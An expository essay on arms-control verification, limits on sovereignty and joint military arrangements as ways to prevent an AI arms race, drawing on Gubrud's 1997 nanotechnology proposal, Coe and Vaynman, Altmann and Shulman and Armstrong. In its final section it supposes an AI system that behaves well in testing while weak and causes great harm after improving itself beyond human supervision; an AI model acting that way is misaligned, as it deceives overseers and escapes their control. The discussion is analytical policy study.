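# Intrusive verification, limits on sovereignty and joint military arrangements as ways to prevent an AI arms race

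## Verification, sovereignty and why rivals seldom accept inspection

An arms race is a competition in which two or more states build up weapons, each largely in response to what the others have or may soon have. Rivals sometimes avoid or end one by agreement, but each needs to know whether the other is complying, and states dislike providing that information. Proposals to overcome this reluctance tend to combine three measures: foreign inspectors on a state's soil, limits on its sovereign right to refuse them, and military arrangements that rivals run jointly. The physicist Mark Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, called for all three to address nuclear weapons, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI). These measures are now relevant to AI because the United States and China are competing to build the most capable systems.

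### The security dilemma

Two states can fall into an arms race even if neither wants to attack. The standard explanation comes from Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). No higher authority enforces promises between states, so each has to protect itself, and many of the ways it does so make other states less safe. Jervis's example is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet of that size could also raid a rival's coast and cut off its colonies, whatever Britain intended. When Germany began building a powerful navy before the First World War, British ministers saw it as directed against Britain (rightly, Jervis thinks) and gave much less thought to how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

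Jervis analyses the problem using two games. In both, each state chooses whether to arm or hold back, and does worst if it holds back while the other arms. In the Stag Hunt, each state likes mutual restraint best and arms only because it fears the other will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each state has that fear but is also tempted to arm, because it would do best by arming while the other holds back. Inspection helps most in a Stag Hunt, where evidence that the other side is complying removes the main reason to arm. Even there, Jervis notes, a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that a peaceful rival will stay peaceful, though it can relieve present worries and warn of trouble. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, evidence of cheating is of little use unless the cheater faces consequences.

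Scholars disagree about how often great powers escape the security dilemma. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that they never escape it and that it almost always makes them compete. The historical record gives this view some support. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, finds about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. But states do sometimes reach agreements, and these vary widely in how much inspection they include, so their rarity is not the only thing to explain.

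### Grades of verification

Arms control usually means an agreement between rivals to limit the development, possession or use of weapons, or of technology that leads to them. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's much-cited 1961 definition, which Vaynman adopts, is wider and includes any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. Verification means collecting and assessing evidence of whether a party is keeping an arms control agreement.

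Deciding how much inspection is enough is as political as it is technical. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the negotiations of early 1963 over a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban needed inspectors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not the output of an instrument. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

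A state that accepts verification gives up part of its sovereign prerogatives, the rights that a state normally keeps to itself. The four that matter for arms control are the rights to close its territory to outsiders, keep military secrets, veto decisions against it, and command its own forces.

| Measure | What the state has to allow | Prerogatives at stake |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means (the other side's own satellites, sensors and intelligence) | No access | Some secrecy |
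| Declarations | Reports on its own weapons and sites | Secrecy |
| Routine inspection | Foreign staff at listed sites, on agreed terms | Closed territory, secrecy |
| Challenge inspection | Foreign staff at any suspected site, at short notice | Closed territory, secrecy, the right to refuse a visit |
| Collective enforcement | Penalties that other states decide | Veto |
| Joint military arrangement (shared command, forces, warning systems, weapons custody or enforcement) | Foreign officers inside its own military decisions | Independent command, secrecy |

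Verification is intrusive when it needs access to a state's territory, facilities, equipment or staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 probably grants the widest right of access of any major treaty. Any member may request a challenge inspection of any facility or location under another member's control, and have it carried out "anywhere without delay". The Center for Nonproliferation Studies points out that this applies whether or not the suspected state has declared the site. A government that signs such a clause largely waives its right to refuse inspections, even though it does not yet know where the inspectors will want to go.

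The veto belongs on the list because a state that can block every ruling against it can be caught cheating without penalty. Separate command is a different problem, because a general who answers to only one government remains a threat to neighbouring states even when every inspection goes well. Gubrud thought an arms race can begin simply because separately commanded forces exist within reach of each other.

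### Why access is dangerous to grant

In 2016 the world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on its militaries. Two rivals could both save money by keeping the same balance of power at a lower level of arms, and in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2019) ask why they seldom do. They think the usual answer, fear of secret cheating, cannot be the whole explanation, because a state can dispel that fear by letting inspectors in. If inspectors could go anywhere at any time, the other side would spot cheating at once and respond, so neither side would have to trust the other.

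One explanation for why rivals seldom accept inspection is that inspectors learn too much. A team that visits a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons also learns how the base is laid out, what else it holds and how an enemy might attack it. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep to the agreement (the security requirement). A range of access sometimes satisfies both requirements, but when the least access that would reassure one side is more than the other can safely give, no agreement is possible.

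A toy calculation makes the point concrete. It is an illustration only, much simpler than Coe and Vaynman's model and not taken from it. Suppose that a state gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if the other side detects it, and that detection has probability p. Cheating does not pay, on average, when

p × L ≥ (1 − p) × G, that is, when p ≥ G / (G + L).

Suppose G is 60 and L is 40, in arbitrary units, so the detection probability p must be at least 0.6. Suppose also that the agreement saves each side 25 in weapons spending. Satellites alone give a p of 0.3, which is too low. Visits to a few declared factories raise it to 0.6, but the host loses secrets worth 10. The host still gains 15 overall, so a deal is possible.

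If, in the same example, the banned work could be going on inside ordinary military bases and laboratories, inspectors would reach 0.6 only if they could enter those as well, and the host's loss in secrets would rise to 40. Accepting would leave the host 15 worse off than having no agreement, so it would refuse even if it had no intention of cheating.

The required probability of detection, G / (G + L), is always below 1 as long as a cheater loses something by being caught. Enough access will therefore always deter cheating, however large the prize, and a deal is ruled out only when that access creates too much military risk. Coe and Vaynman prove the corresponding result for their own model: if openness carried no military risk, rivals would always reach an agreement. A larger prize still makes a deal harder because it demands more access. If L is 40, raising G from 60 to 360 raises the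 required probability from 0.6 to 0.9.

The calculation leaves out time. Detection has to come early enough for the other party to act, and an agreement is fragile if either party can "break out", meaning leave or cheat fast enough to gain an advantage before the other can respond.

Coe and Vaynman's best evidence comes from the years between the world wars, when the same governments agreed to limit one kind of weapon but not others. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships and provided for no inspectors. None were needed, because battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and spies and newspapers kept count. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because a country with conscription can expand its army quickly and a factory that makes airliners can switch to bombers. Such inspections were feasible, since the Allies had supervised German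 disarmament after 1919 and thought it had worked. Britain still refused them, to hide military weakness rather than a violation. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that stocks of war material were in some respects dangerously low, which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. Inspections would also have shown France how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth.

The paper finds the same pattern in Iraq, which obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. It attributes this mainly to Saddam Hussein's fear that Washington would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow him. By contrast, the superpowers signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987 after negotiators had redesigned the inspections to reveal less. Together with the rest of the Cold War, these cases cover almost 40 per cent of the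 world's arming in two centuries, so the trade-off is at least not a marginal concern. The evidence is weakest on the Soviet side, where historians have far fewer records of what officials said to each other than they have for Washington or London.

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, doubts that states with hostile designs will ever limit the capabilities those designs depend on. It adds that Washington, anxious to protect the arms control process, seldom acts on violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. On Coe and Vaynman's account, hostile aims need not be fatal to an agreement if cheating brings a prompt response, but NIPP disputes that the response will come. In terms of the toy calculation, NIPP is claiming that L, the cheater's loss if caught, is small. If L falls from 40 to 10 while G stays at 60, the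 required probability of detection rises from 0.6 to about 0.86. If L is zero, no inspection, however thorough, makes cheating a losing bet.

States can soften the trade-off by having a third party inspect and report only whether a state is complying, but both sides must believe the third party is impartial and free of spies (the CIA reportedly penetrated the United Nations teams in Iraq). Better sensors can also help by making access unnecessary. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that governments are most willing to try intrusive monitoring when upheaval inside a rival state has made them less certain that it would cheat. They then consider a deal worth the risk, but only if it includes inspections. That would help explain why the INF Treaty, with its extensive inspections, came when each superpower was unsure what the other's leaders wanted.

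### Silos, fermenters and the dead zone

Giving inspectors access does a state more harm with some technologies than with others, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces the difference to the technology itself. Nearly every technology has both military and civilian uses, and the paper describes the overlap with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much an inspector learns on each visit about matters outside the agreement.

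Long-range missiles in silos are relatively easy to verify. A silo is large, fixed and isolated, it has no civilian counterpart, and the missile inside has only one use. Daley contrasts it with a fermenter, a steel tank for growing microbes. The same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, so an observer outside the building can't tell which is being made, while an inspector inside may see commercial processes unrelated to weapons.

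Missiles were once harder to verify. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing them but failed to agree, yet in the 1970s they agreed on limits in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) without any inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe emphasize a change in the rockets. American analysts had located the main Soviet space-launch sites by 1962, but the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch facilities for spacecraft and missiles. By the end of the decade, missiles were going into silos, while space rockets had grown larger and stayed on their well-known pads. Both changes probably helped. If the second explanation is even partly right, states can make a technology easier to verify by the way they build and deploy it, without waiting for better sensors.

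Most technologies are less clear-cut than silos or fermenters. Nuclear fuel plants are hard to tell from bomb plants, but they sit apart from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so states have been able to let inspectors in. Warships are easy to tell from freighters, but shipyards hold many other secrets, so governments have preferred to rely on their own intelligence gathering.

Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" contains technologies that are both hard to distinguish and deeply integrated. Anti-satellite weapons entered it during the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In three failed rounds of talks in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators kept asking to add the American Space Shuttle to the list of banned systems. The Americans refused and could not find a way to prove the shuttle harmless. By then the American armed forces relied on satellites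 for surveillance and precision strikes, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures from inspection could create an unacceptable risk.

Of the 24 technologies in the dataset, five spent some period in the dead zone, and the only agreement reached there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing verification system. Five is a small sample, and each case has other possible explanations. The anti-satellite talks, for example, may have failed because détente was ending.

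### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone for arms control. A military AI system differs from a civilian one only in its code, and a government that showed the code to a rival might expose other weapons and commercial products that depend on it. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization," but they are slightly more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe about narrow limits on particular military uses.

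The case for monitoring depends on hardware. Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips, which repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers. The processing power used to train or run a model is called compute. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The total depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would get through a little under 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A developer who used only 1,000 of these chips to avoid notice would need almost three years for the same run.

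Large training runs therefore need large sites. Daley describes a cluster of thousands of advanced chips as an industrial installation that needs power, cooling and networking, and depends on a semiconductor supply chain with few suppliers. Satellites can help find it, and officials can count its chips. In those respects it resembles a missile silo more than a fermenter. Its use is harder to verify, because the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

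Where AI falls on the first variable therefore depends on what an agreement limits. If it bans military uses, inspectors have to establish what a model is for, and Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism looks justified. Limiting the size of training runs, whatever their purpose, would only require inspectors to establish how much compute a run used. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar choice in a footnote on the interwar years. The powers could have banned all motor vehicles, so that nobody had to tell a lorry from an army transport, but civilians would have lost the use of them too. A ceiling on all large training runs would likewise simplify verification but restrict civilian AI, and how much it does so depends on where the ceiling is set.

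Vaynman and Volpe's evidence does not settle whether such a ceiling could work. Their dataset leaves out the means of producing weapons and components such as microprocessors, and a computing cluster is closer to those than to a weapon. Their conclusion about AI is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one for military applications.

Compute is also an imperfect measure of the abilities that worry governments. Better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of FLOP, and developers can add abilities to a finished model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, with no new training run to detect. A compute threshold would therefore need regular revision.

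There is less room for argument about integration. To check that a run stayed under a threshold, Daley expects a monitor to ask about chip inventories, the connections between chips, network traffic and perhaps the training work itself. A rival could use the answers to work out how fast a country can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. Engineers are working on ways to confirm the size of a run without revealing the rest, but Daley regards their success against a hostile state as still conjecture. Security is therefore likely to be the harder of Coe and Vaynman's two requirements for compute limits to meet, because a large cluster is difficult to hide but is also one of the last places a government would want a rival's inspectors to see.

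## Gubrud's 1997 proposal for nanotechnology and artificial intelligence

Gubrud was working at the University of Maryland when he wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* for a 1997 conference of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that promotes nanotechnology. American planners at the time thought "peer competitors" might emerge between 2005 and 2025, and they trusted better sensors and guided weapons to keep the United States ahead. Gubrud thought the bigger change would be in how fast a state could produce weapons of any kind, and he based his case for inspection and joint forces on that prediction.

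Gubrud had in mind molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building products atom by atom. The engineer K. Eric Drexler had made the idea widely known in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The central machine, the assembler, would pick up molecules and bond each one in a planned position. As evidence that this was possible, Drexler pointed to ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, which already build complex molecules by following genetic instructions. An assembler could also build another assembler, and most of Gubrud's argument follows from that.

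### How a late start becomes a large deficit

Gubrud did not expect any country to get assemblers long before the others. Nobody was racing to build them in 1997, but he thought a race would begin once they looked about five years away, with the United States, Japan and Europe in front and Russia, China, India and Israel among those behind them. Getting assemblers a few years early would cost a great deal, so countries that could not afford a crash programme would not be far behind. He therefore concentrated on a confrontation between rough equals.

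In Gubrud's scenario, assemblers first copy themselves, perhaps every 15 minutes, and then build larger production machines, which make the weapons. With mature technology, the whole process might take a day. A state that starts late misses generations of copying, and each one it misses roughly halves its forces relative to its rival's.

Gubrud does not work out an example, but the arithmetic is simple. If one side starts with a delay of d, and the copying time is T, its rival's advantage is

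2^(d/T) to 1.

If T is 15 minutes, a side that starts an hour late is four generations behind, a disadvantage of 16 to 1. If it starts two hours late, the disadvantage is 256 to 1.

The early starter's advantage disappears when materials and energy run out, which Gubrud thought could happen within hours. Suppose, for illustration, that each state has enough material for 20 doublings, multiplying its first stock about a million times. The early starter finishes after five hours, when its rival, which started an hour late, has a sixteenth as much. The rival keeps doubling its stock every 15 minutes and draws level at the end of the sixth hour. The early starter therefore has an overwhelming lead for several hours and knows roughly when it will end, which gives it a strong reason to attack before then. Gubrud thought that even a lead of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise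 attack.

Starting at the same moment would not remove the danger, because the two sides' machines would never match exactly. If one side's assemblers copy themselves in 15 minutes and the other's in 20, the faster side will have 32 times as many after five hours, provided neither has run out of materials.

Gubrud expected governments to build up their forces cautiously at first, each adding a little and the others responding. But a state with assemblers could multiply its arsenal at very little cost, and he doubted that any state would hold its forces far below what it could cheaply build. This political judgement is contestable. Gubrud notes that neither superpower built as many nuclear weapons as it could have afforded during the Cold War. His explanation is that they already had more than enough, which would be harder to say of weapons whose value depends on outnumbering the other side's.

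### Forces in contact

A build-up of this kind is more likely to end in war if each side has much to gain by attacking first. Gubrud argues that both would wherever their forces share the same space, and his main examples are the sea and orbit.

Missile submarines helped stabilise the Cold War because they could hide and retaliate. Gubrud thinks nothing as large as a submarine could hide in an ocean full of tiny sensors. Both sides would fill the water with small armed machines, and the two fleets would mingle instead of facing each other across a line. An attacker could order all its machines to fire at the same moment. The victim's machines might retaliate automatically, but their warning signals could travel no faster than light and would be delayed further at every relay. As the fleets grew, the distance between neighbouring enemy machines would shrink, and so would the time needed for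 an attack. Orbit would be worse, because weapons there could use beams that travel at or near the speed of light. On land, missiles massed along a border would leave very little warning time, though it would not keep shrinking as the build-up continued.

Gubrud's conclusion is less certain than the arithmetic of copying. A first strike is worthwhile only if it destroys enough of the enemy's forces, and Gubrud concedes that small, numerous machines would be better at surviving. In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005), the German physicist Jürgen Altmann reviewed possible countermeasures to military nanotechnology but could not predict how well they would work. He saw no sign, however, that defence would dominate. This supports Gubrud's worry but does not establish his particular scenario.

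### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

Gubrud considers several ways nanotechnology could weaken nuclear deterrence, which might otherwise prevent any attack, however many small machines a state had. Self-copying diggers could build deep shelters for a whole population, possibly within days. Factories could make almost any number of interceptors. Insect-sized devices could secretly enter a rival's territory and disable its missiles. States traditionally tolerate spying in peacetime, so a rival that found such devices might not know whether they were there to spy or to begin an attack.

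Gubrud points out that all these scenarios assume the nuclear state does not respond. It could hide its weapons better, or build tens of thousands more with ordinary technology. With assemblers it could build millions, some designed to spread radiation, which might be especially harmful to nanomachines. The result could be a larger and stranger nuclear arms race rather than the end of deterrence.

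Gubrud never quite settles whether nuclear deterrence would survive nanotechnology. In the paper's middle sections he describes nuclear weapons as a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology becomes very refined, but in the conclusion he says deterrence will be obsolete. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that governments could no longer be sure deterrence would hold. That may be enough for his argument, because although he thought it implausible that any nation would gain a lead large enough to disarm the others, he considered the fear of such a lead the most compelling reason to expect an arms race.

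### Artificial intelligence without assemblers

Gubrud thought AI might create the same problem even if assemblers proved unworkable. He is often credited with the first use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence", by which he meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can do essentially any industrial or military job that needs human intelligence. These systems did not have to be conscious or resemble people.

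Gubrud argues that people, more than materials or technology, limited military production during the Cold War. Engineers and workers take some twenty years to raise and educate, get tired, make mistakes, and sometimes refuse to fight or to build weapons. A state could copy a capable AI system as fast as it could make computers. Once such systems ran the mines, factories and armed forces, a government could order a build-up without delay or resistance. A fully automated industry could also build more of itself and so grow exponentially.

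Gubrud says that production by robots in ordinary factories would be much slower. Robots would still have to mine, smelt, machine and transport materials, which would take much longer than minutes. Suppose an automated industry took a year to double. A month's delay would then give the rival an advantage of about 1.06 to 1, and a year's delay would give it 2 to 1. A state that noticed a rival's build-up after a few weeks could still catch up, which it could not do with 15-minute copying. Considering production alone, AI would therefore cause a milder form of the instability.

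Research, however, might produce a lead in quality without any new factories. Gubrud imagines large numbers of AI systems working together on weapons design. He also considers that they might improve themselves, producing an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability as AI systems take over the research that improves AI. He gives no rate for this, so the formula cannot be applied to it. He compares faster progress to the tides near a black hole, which pull the near end of a falling object away from the far end. It would likewise widen small differences between countries and strain political and military balances that had always been makeshift.

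Gubrud thought the worst case was for assemblers and advanced AI to arrive together, or for AI to arrive first and be ready to design products for the assemblers. If assemblers came first, the world might at least have time to get used to self-copying industry.

### The remedy

Gubrud accepted that an outright ban on making weapons with assemblers looked impractical and unverifiable. He worried most about the quantity of weapons, so he proposed limiting that. States would promise not to produce arms on a vast scale or prepare facilities to do so. To show that it was keeping the promise, each state would voluntarily let its treaty partners maintain agreed monitoring equipment on its own territory.

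This is more practical than inspecting every laboratory, but his own forecast implies that it would become less effective as the technology matured and the danger grew. Early assemblers would probably need vats of fluid, special raw materials and a lot of energy, which monitors could look for. Mature ones would take materials from their surroundings and build whatever facilities they needed. If a build-up takes a day, finding a site empty gives inspectors little assurance that it will still be empty two days later.

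Gubrud wanted the agreement in place while nations were still at peace, because it is easier to prevent an arms race than to persuade states already in one to admit monitors. Besides continued nuclear disarmament, the step he considered most important in 1997 was a global treaty banning the placing or testing of destructive devices in orbit and the targeting of objects in space from the ground. The Pari Center's *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction* notes that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans weapons of mass destruction from space. Gubrud's treaty would have gone well beyond that. He also wanted states to settle who owns the resources of the oceans and of space before technology made them worth fighting over. He expected local production to replace much of world trade, so that countries would lose a strong common interest in peace just as these disputes began.

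Gubrud proposes all three measures in a single sentence. He writes that before nations can do without huge arsenals, they have to build mutual trust by opening themselves to intrusive verification, which means giving up "some of the prerogatives of sovereignty", and by taking part in cooperative military arrangements. He gives the inspectors a task, but he does not say which forces states would share, who would command them or how the members would make decisions.

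The final stage is an integrated international security system, "in effect a single global regime". Gubrud did not want a world government, which he feared could become a tyranny. Nations would agree on common laws and norms but keep the right to make local laws. This system differs less from a world government than he suggests, since a body that can stop any state from arming holds the most important power a government has, even if states still control their own schools and taxes.

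Gubrud acknowledges that arms control has no natural supporters except a public afraid of war, and that the public is least afraid in quiet periods, when agreement would be easiest. In his view, the governments that had won the Cold War were making poor use of such a period by keeping large nuclear arsenals. He concedes in the abstract of *Nanotechnology and International Security* that any control regime would need "unprecedented levels of cooperation and restraint".

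Gubrud's most damaging concession is that he expected a weak regime to fail if states went on threatening each other, because some would withdraw in a serious crisis. With ordinary weapons the others would have months or years to respond, but with assemblers, breakout could take hours. Even if monitors reported it at once, the other states would have to start copying immediately or fall behind, and the race the agreement was meant to prevent would begin. This explains why he went beyond inspection. If any state with its own forces and factories can leave within a day, the danger remains until states no longer confront each other with separate forces. Gubrud does not explain how rivals would get from inspection to that arrangement, and they would have to rely on the fragile inspection regime in the meantime.

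### Drexler's reliance on defence

Drexler had seen much the same threat eleven years earlier. According to Altmann, Drexler warned in his first book that a state with assemblers could quickly build advanced weapons in large numbers or wage a kind of germ warfare, and could use AI to design weapons, plan strategy and fight.

Drexler put more weight on defence. He proposed "active shields", automated systems that would find and destroy hostile machines much as the immune system deals with microbes. He doubted that anyone could police a worldwide ban on the technology and wanted cooperating democracies to develop it first. The Foresight Institute's *DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS* presents a later version of the idea, called "multipolar active shields".

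Gubrud's paper suggests two objections to this approach. A shield that works against terrorists or accidents may not work against a state with equally good machines. Shelters and interceptors also recreate the security dilemma, because a state that can survive retaliation is freer to attack, and this alarms the other side. Gubrud's own remedy avoids the problem only if states can be persuaded to give up the capacity for large-scale attack, so the disagreement is about whether effective defences or effective political restraint is less unlikely.

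Drexler and his co-authors returned to the subject of cooperation in a later book. In its chapter on policy, the Foresight Institute's *policy and prospects*, they observed that alliances among democracies were loosening as the Soviet threat declined, and they feared a drift from friendship into "peaceful hostility". But they also thought that several nearly equal centres of technology would have incentives to integrate and cooperate. Gubrud treats near-equality as the unstable case. The two views are compatible, since equals who cannot be sure of winning a race have good reason to avoid it but are also most exposed if an agreement breaks down.

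### Altmann's limits on military nanotechnology

Altmann, who wrote a paper with Gubrud in 2002, took a more practical approach. His study for the German Foundation for Peace Research leaves assemblers aside and covers uses of nanotechnology that he thought were mostly ten or more years away, such as tiny sensors, very small robots and much better computers. He considered which of these uses states should limit before anyone deploys them.

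This is preventive arms control. Altmann argues for acting early because the superpowers found it very hard to agree on reducing hydrogen bombs, long-range missiles and multiple warheads once they had deployed them. The method has four steps: study the technology, study its military uses, judge both against a set of criteria, and work out limits and ways to verify them. The criteria are whether a use would undermine existing treaties or the laws of war, make war or an arms race more likely, or endanger people, the environment or society in peacetime.

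He recommends limits in seven areas.

| Area | Proposed limit | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered sensors | Ban on self-contained sensors smaller than 3 to 5 cm | On-site inspection with magnifying equipment |
| New conventional weapons | Ban on metal-free small arms and ammunition, and on missiles smaller than 0.2 to 0.5 m | Inspection of military sites, test grounds and factories |
| Implants and body manipulation | Ten-year moratorium on non-medical uses | If needed, access to medical records and interviews |
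| Armed vehicles and aircraft without crews | Ban on reusable systems | Visits, data exchanges, observation of exercises, national technical means |
| Small mobile robots | Ban below 0.2 to 0.5 m, with narrow exceptions such as surgery | Inspection of military, industrial and biological sites, with microscopes |
| Space weapons | Complete ban | Radar and telescopes on the ground, inspection before launch |
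| Chemical and biological weapons | Existing treaties to cover artificial agents as well | Existing chemical inspections, and a new protocol for biology |

Most of the limits concern things an inspector can see. Altmann defined the ban on small robots by size and movement because checking their purpose, weapons or degree of independence would mean opening the machine or reading its software. The ban therefore covers harmless machines too. He would extend it to civilian robots and even to toys below about 20 cm, with exceptions for a few uses such as inspecting narrow pipes and exploring collapsed buildings. A ceiling on the size of AI training runs would similarly be easier to verify than a rule about a system's purpose, but would also restrict some harmless systems.

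For autonomous weapons, Gubrud would prefer a ban on all reusable armed systems without crews, because observers could see the weapons from a few metres away. If states refused that, he would settle for a rule that a human must decide when a weapon fires. He admits that nobody could verify this second rule, since an owner could easily change the software afterwards and inspecting it would be "prohibitively intrusive". He still thinks the rule worth having, because most laws of war set standards for judging conduct later and do not depend on inspection beforehand.

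Altmann estimates that the United States was spending four to ten times as much on military nanotechnology as the rest of the world combined, and says it was probably in "a virtual arms race with itself". Restraint would therefore reduce its security little for a considerable time, and would slow the spread of weapons that could later threaten Americans. He recognises that the American government of the day was not receptive. Other states might go ahead without it, as they had with the 1997 convention against landmines.

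Governments did not adopt Altmann's proposed ban on armed aircraft without crews, the limit that has turned out to matter most. When he wrote, few armed forces had such aircraft, and he named the Hellfire missile on the American Predator drone as the main thing a ban would have to remove. Armed drones are now common. The limits on heavy weapons in Europe, which he wanted to preserve and extend to new machines, have also broken down, and Russia formally left the treaty that set them in 2023. Preventive arms control requires governments to give up an advantage before they know how large it is, and Altmann's careful choice of verifiable limits did not give them enough reason to do so.

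At the end of the study, Altmann reaches a position close to Gubrud's by different reasoning. Citizens already accept state inspectors who check workplaces, pollution and company accounts, and controlling small, widespread technologies between states would take similar powers. But armed forces depend on secrecy and on exploiting new technology, so Altmann concludes that inspection deep enough to control the technology might leave national armed forces unable to guarantee security. He suggests gradually strengthening international institutions and criminal law, towards an international monopoly of legitimate force. Coe and Vaynman would expect the same conflict between inspection and secrecy to prevent any agreement. Altmann shows why rivals might come to need a common security system, but not that they would accept one.

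### What remains without assemblers

No one is known to have built a working assembler, and researchers already disagreed about whether anyone could when Altmann wrote. The chemist Richard Smalley declared in 2001 that self-copying mechanical nanorobots were "simply not possible in our world". Drexler and colleagues published a rebuttal, and a further exchange in 2003 clarified little. Altmann knew of no refereed paper that criticised the basic concept. Since the concept did not obviously break any law of nature, he thought people should take it seriously as a possibility.

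Much of what is now called nanotechnology differs from what Drexler described. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* explains that carbon nanotubes, structures folded from DNA and microscopes that can image or move single atoms do not qualify as atomically precise manufacturing, because they do not allow programmable manufacturing of large objects. Protein design, the first step that Drexler described, has made real progress. In 1986 the best computer programs could not predict how a long natural protein would fold. Programs such as AlphaFold now do this routinely, and biochemists design new proteins from scratch. Those proteins can bind to a target or speed up a reaction, but they are a long way from a general-purpose factory that copies itself in 15 minutes.

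Several of Gubrud's premises fail without assemblers. The most important is the day-long build-up, on which the 16-to-1 deficit after an hour depends. Oceans packed with tiny warships and shelters dug for a whole population in days also require very cheap self-copying production.

The fear of falling behind does not depend on assemblers. In *The Transhuman Security Dilemma*, McIntosh (2010) finds it in genetics, biotechnology and AI as well as nanotechnology, and among firms as well as states. Gubrud's point about labour also holds without assemblers, because AI that can replace engineers and soldiers would remove a limit on military power regardless of how factories worked. So does a weaker form of his argument about forces in contact. Altmann thought that opposing autonomous weapons at close range could mistake each other's movements for an attack and start an unintended war, and that small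 satellites already in orbit could ram or disable others with little warning.

It is less clear whether Gubrud's nuclear premise applies to AI. His shelters and swarms of interceptors mostly rely on assemblers, but AI might threaten nuclear forces in other ways, for example by helping to find them. RAND and Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) still treated it as an open question whether artificial general intelligence would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive abilities.

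The remedy would also change without assemblers. If production doubles every 15 minutes, a state falls 4 to 1 behind in half an hour, which is too soon for inspectors to report or a council to meet. If automated industry doubled once a year, the same deficit would take two years to build up, and inspectors who visited every few months could give useful warning. The case for going straight to a single security system would be weaker, and the case for monitoring considerably stronger. However, this applies only to weapons production. If AI research sped itself up, inspectors would have to detect a change in software in time, and Gubrud's paper gives no estimate of how long they would have.

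## Whether an AI race gives states stronger reasons to agree

Several writers had called for regulation to slow AI down and give people time to make it safe. Others replied that competition between countries would defeat any such rules, and some pointed to the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, focused his work on arms control on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), he examined where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. In a 2011 extended abstract, Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states would gain more from controlling AI than from nuclear treaties, but would find it harder to coordinate.

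### How AI differs from the bomb

Shulman and Armstrong did not expect drones and other automated weapons to upset the balance between great powers, because a state slightly behind could still rely on older weapons, including nuclear ones. They worried more about the pace of research. Suppose an intelligence explosion made research 20 times faster. A state that began one three months before its rival would have done five years' worth of research at the old pace by the time the rival started. Leads of three months or more are ordinary. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the Soviet Union, which was second, had extensive help from spies. A state many generations ahead in technology would be much more likely than a state one generation ahead to be able to disarm a nuclear-armed rival safely.

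Developing AI is also dangerous in itself. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a nuclear test might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and judged it extremely unlikely, so there is little historical evidence on whether leaders would delay a decisive weapon because of a serious risk of global catastrophe. An AI system might behave well in testing, while it was weak, and cause great harm after it had improved itself. Haste would add to the danger, because states could speed up research by giving AI systems more computing power, but people would then be unable to supervise the research in detail. Everyone would bear the risk of an accident, while the winner would get most of the benefit. The states least worried about the risk would be the most likely to take the lead.

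States may have stronger reasons to agree on preventing an AI arms race than a nuclear one. One more nuclear state is not an overwhelming threat, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and existing nuclear powers protect their allies. By contrast, an AI capable of an intelligence explosion would put every other state at risk as soon as someone built it.

The same features would make an agreement harder to keep. A bomb needs rare materials and large specialised equipment, whereas Shulman and Armstrong thought AI research needed only skilled people and computers. Verification would therefore require "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and computers throughout each state's territory. Punishment might come too late, because a state that secretly completed an intelligence explosion could withstand any sanctions. In the earlier inspection example, this would mean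 that a cheater gains more if it succeeds and loses less if it is caught, so detection has to be nearly certain.

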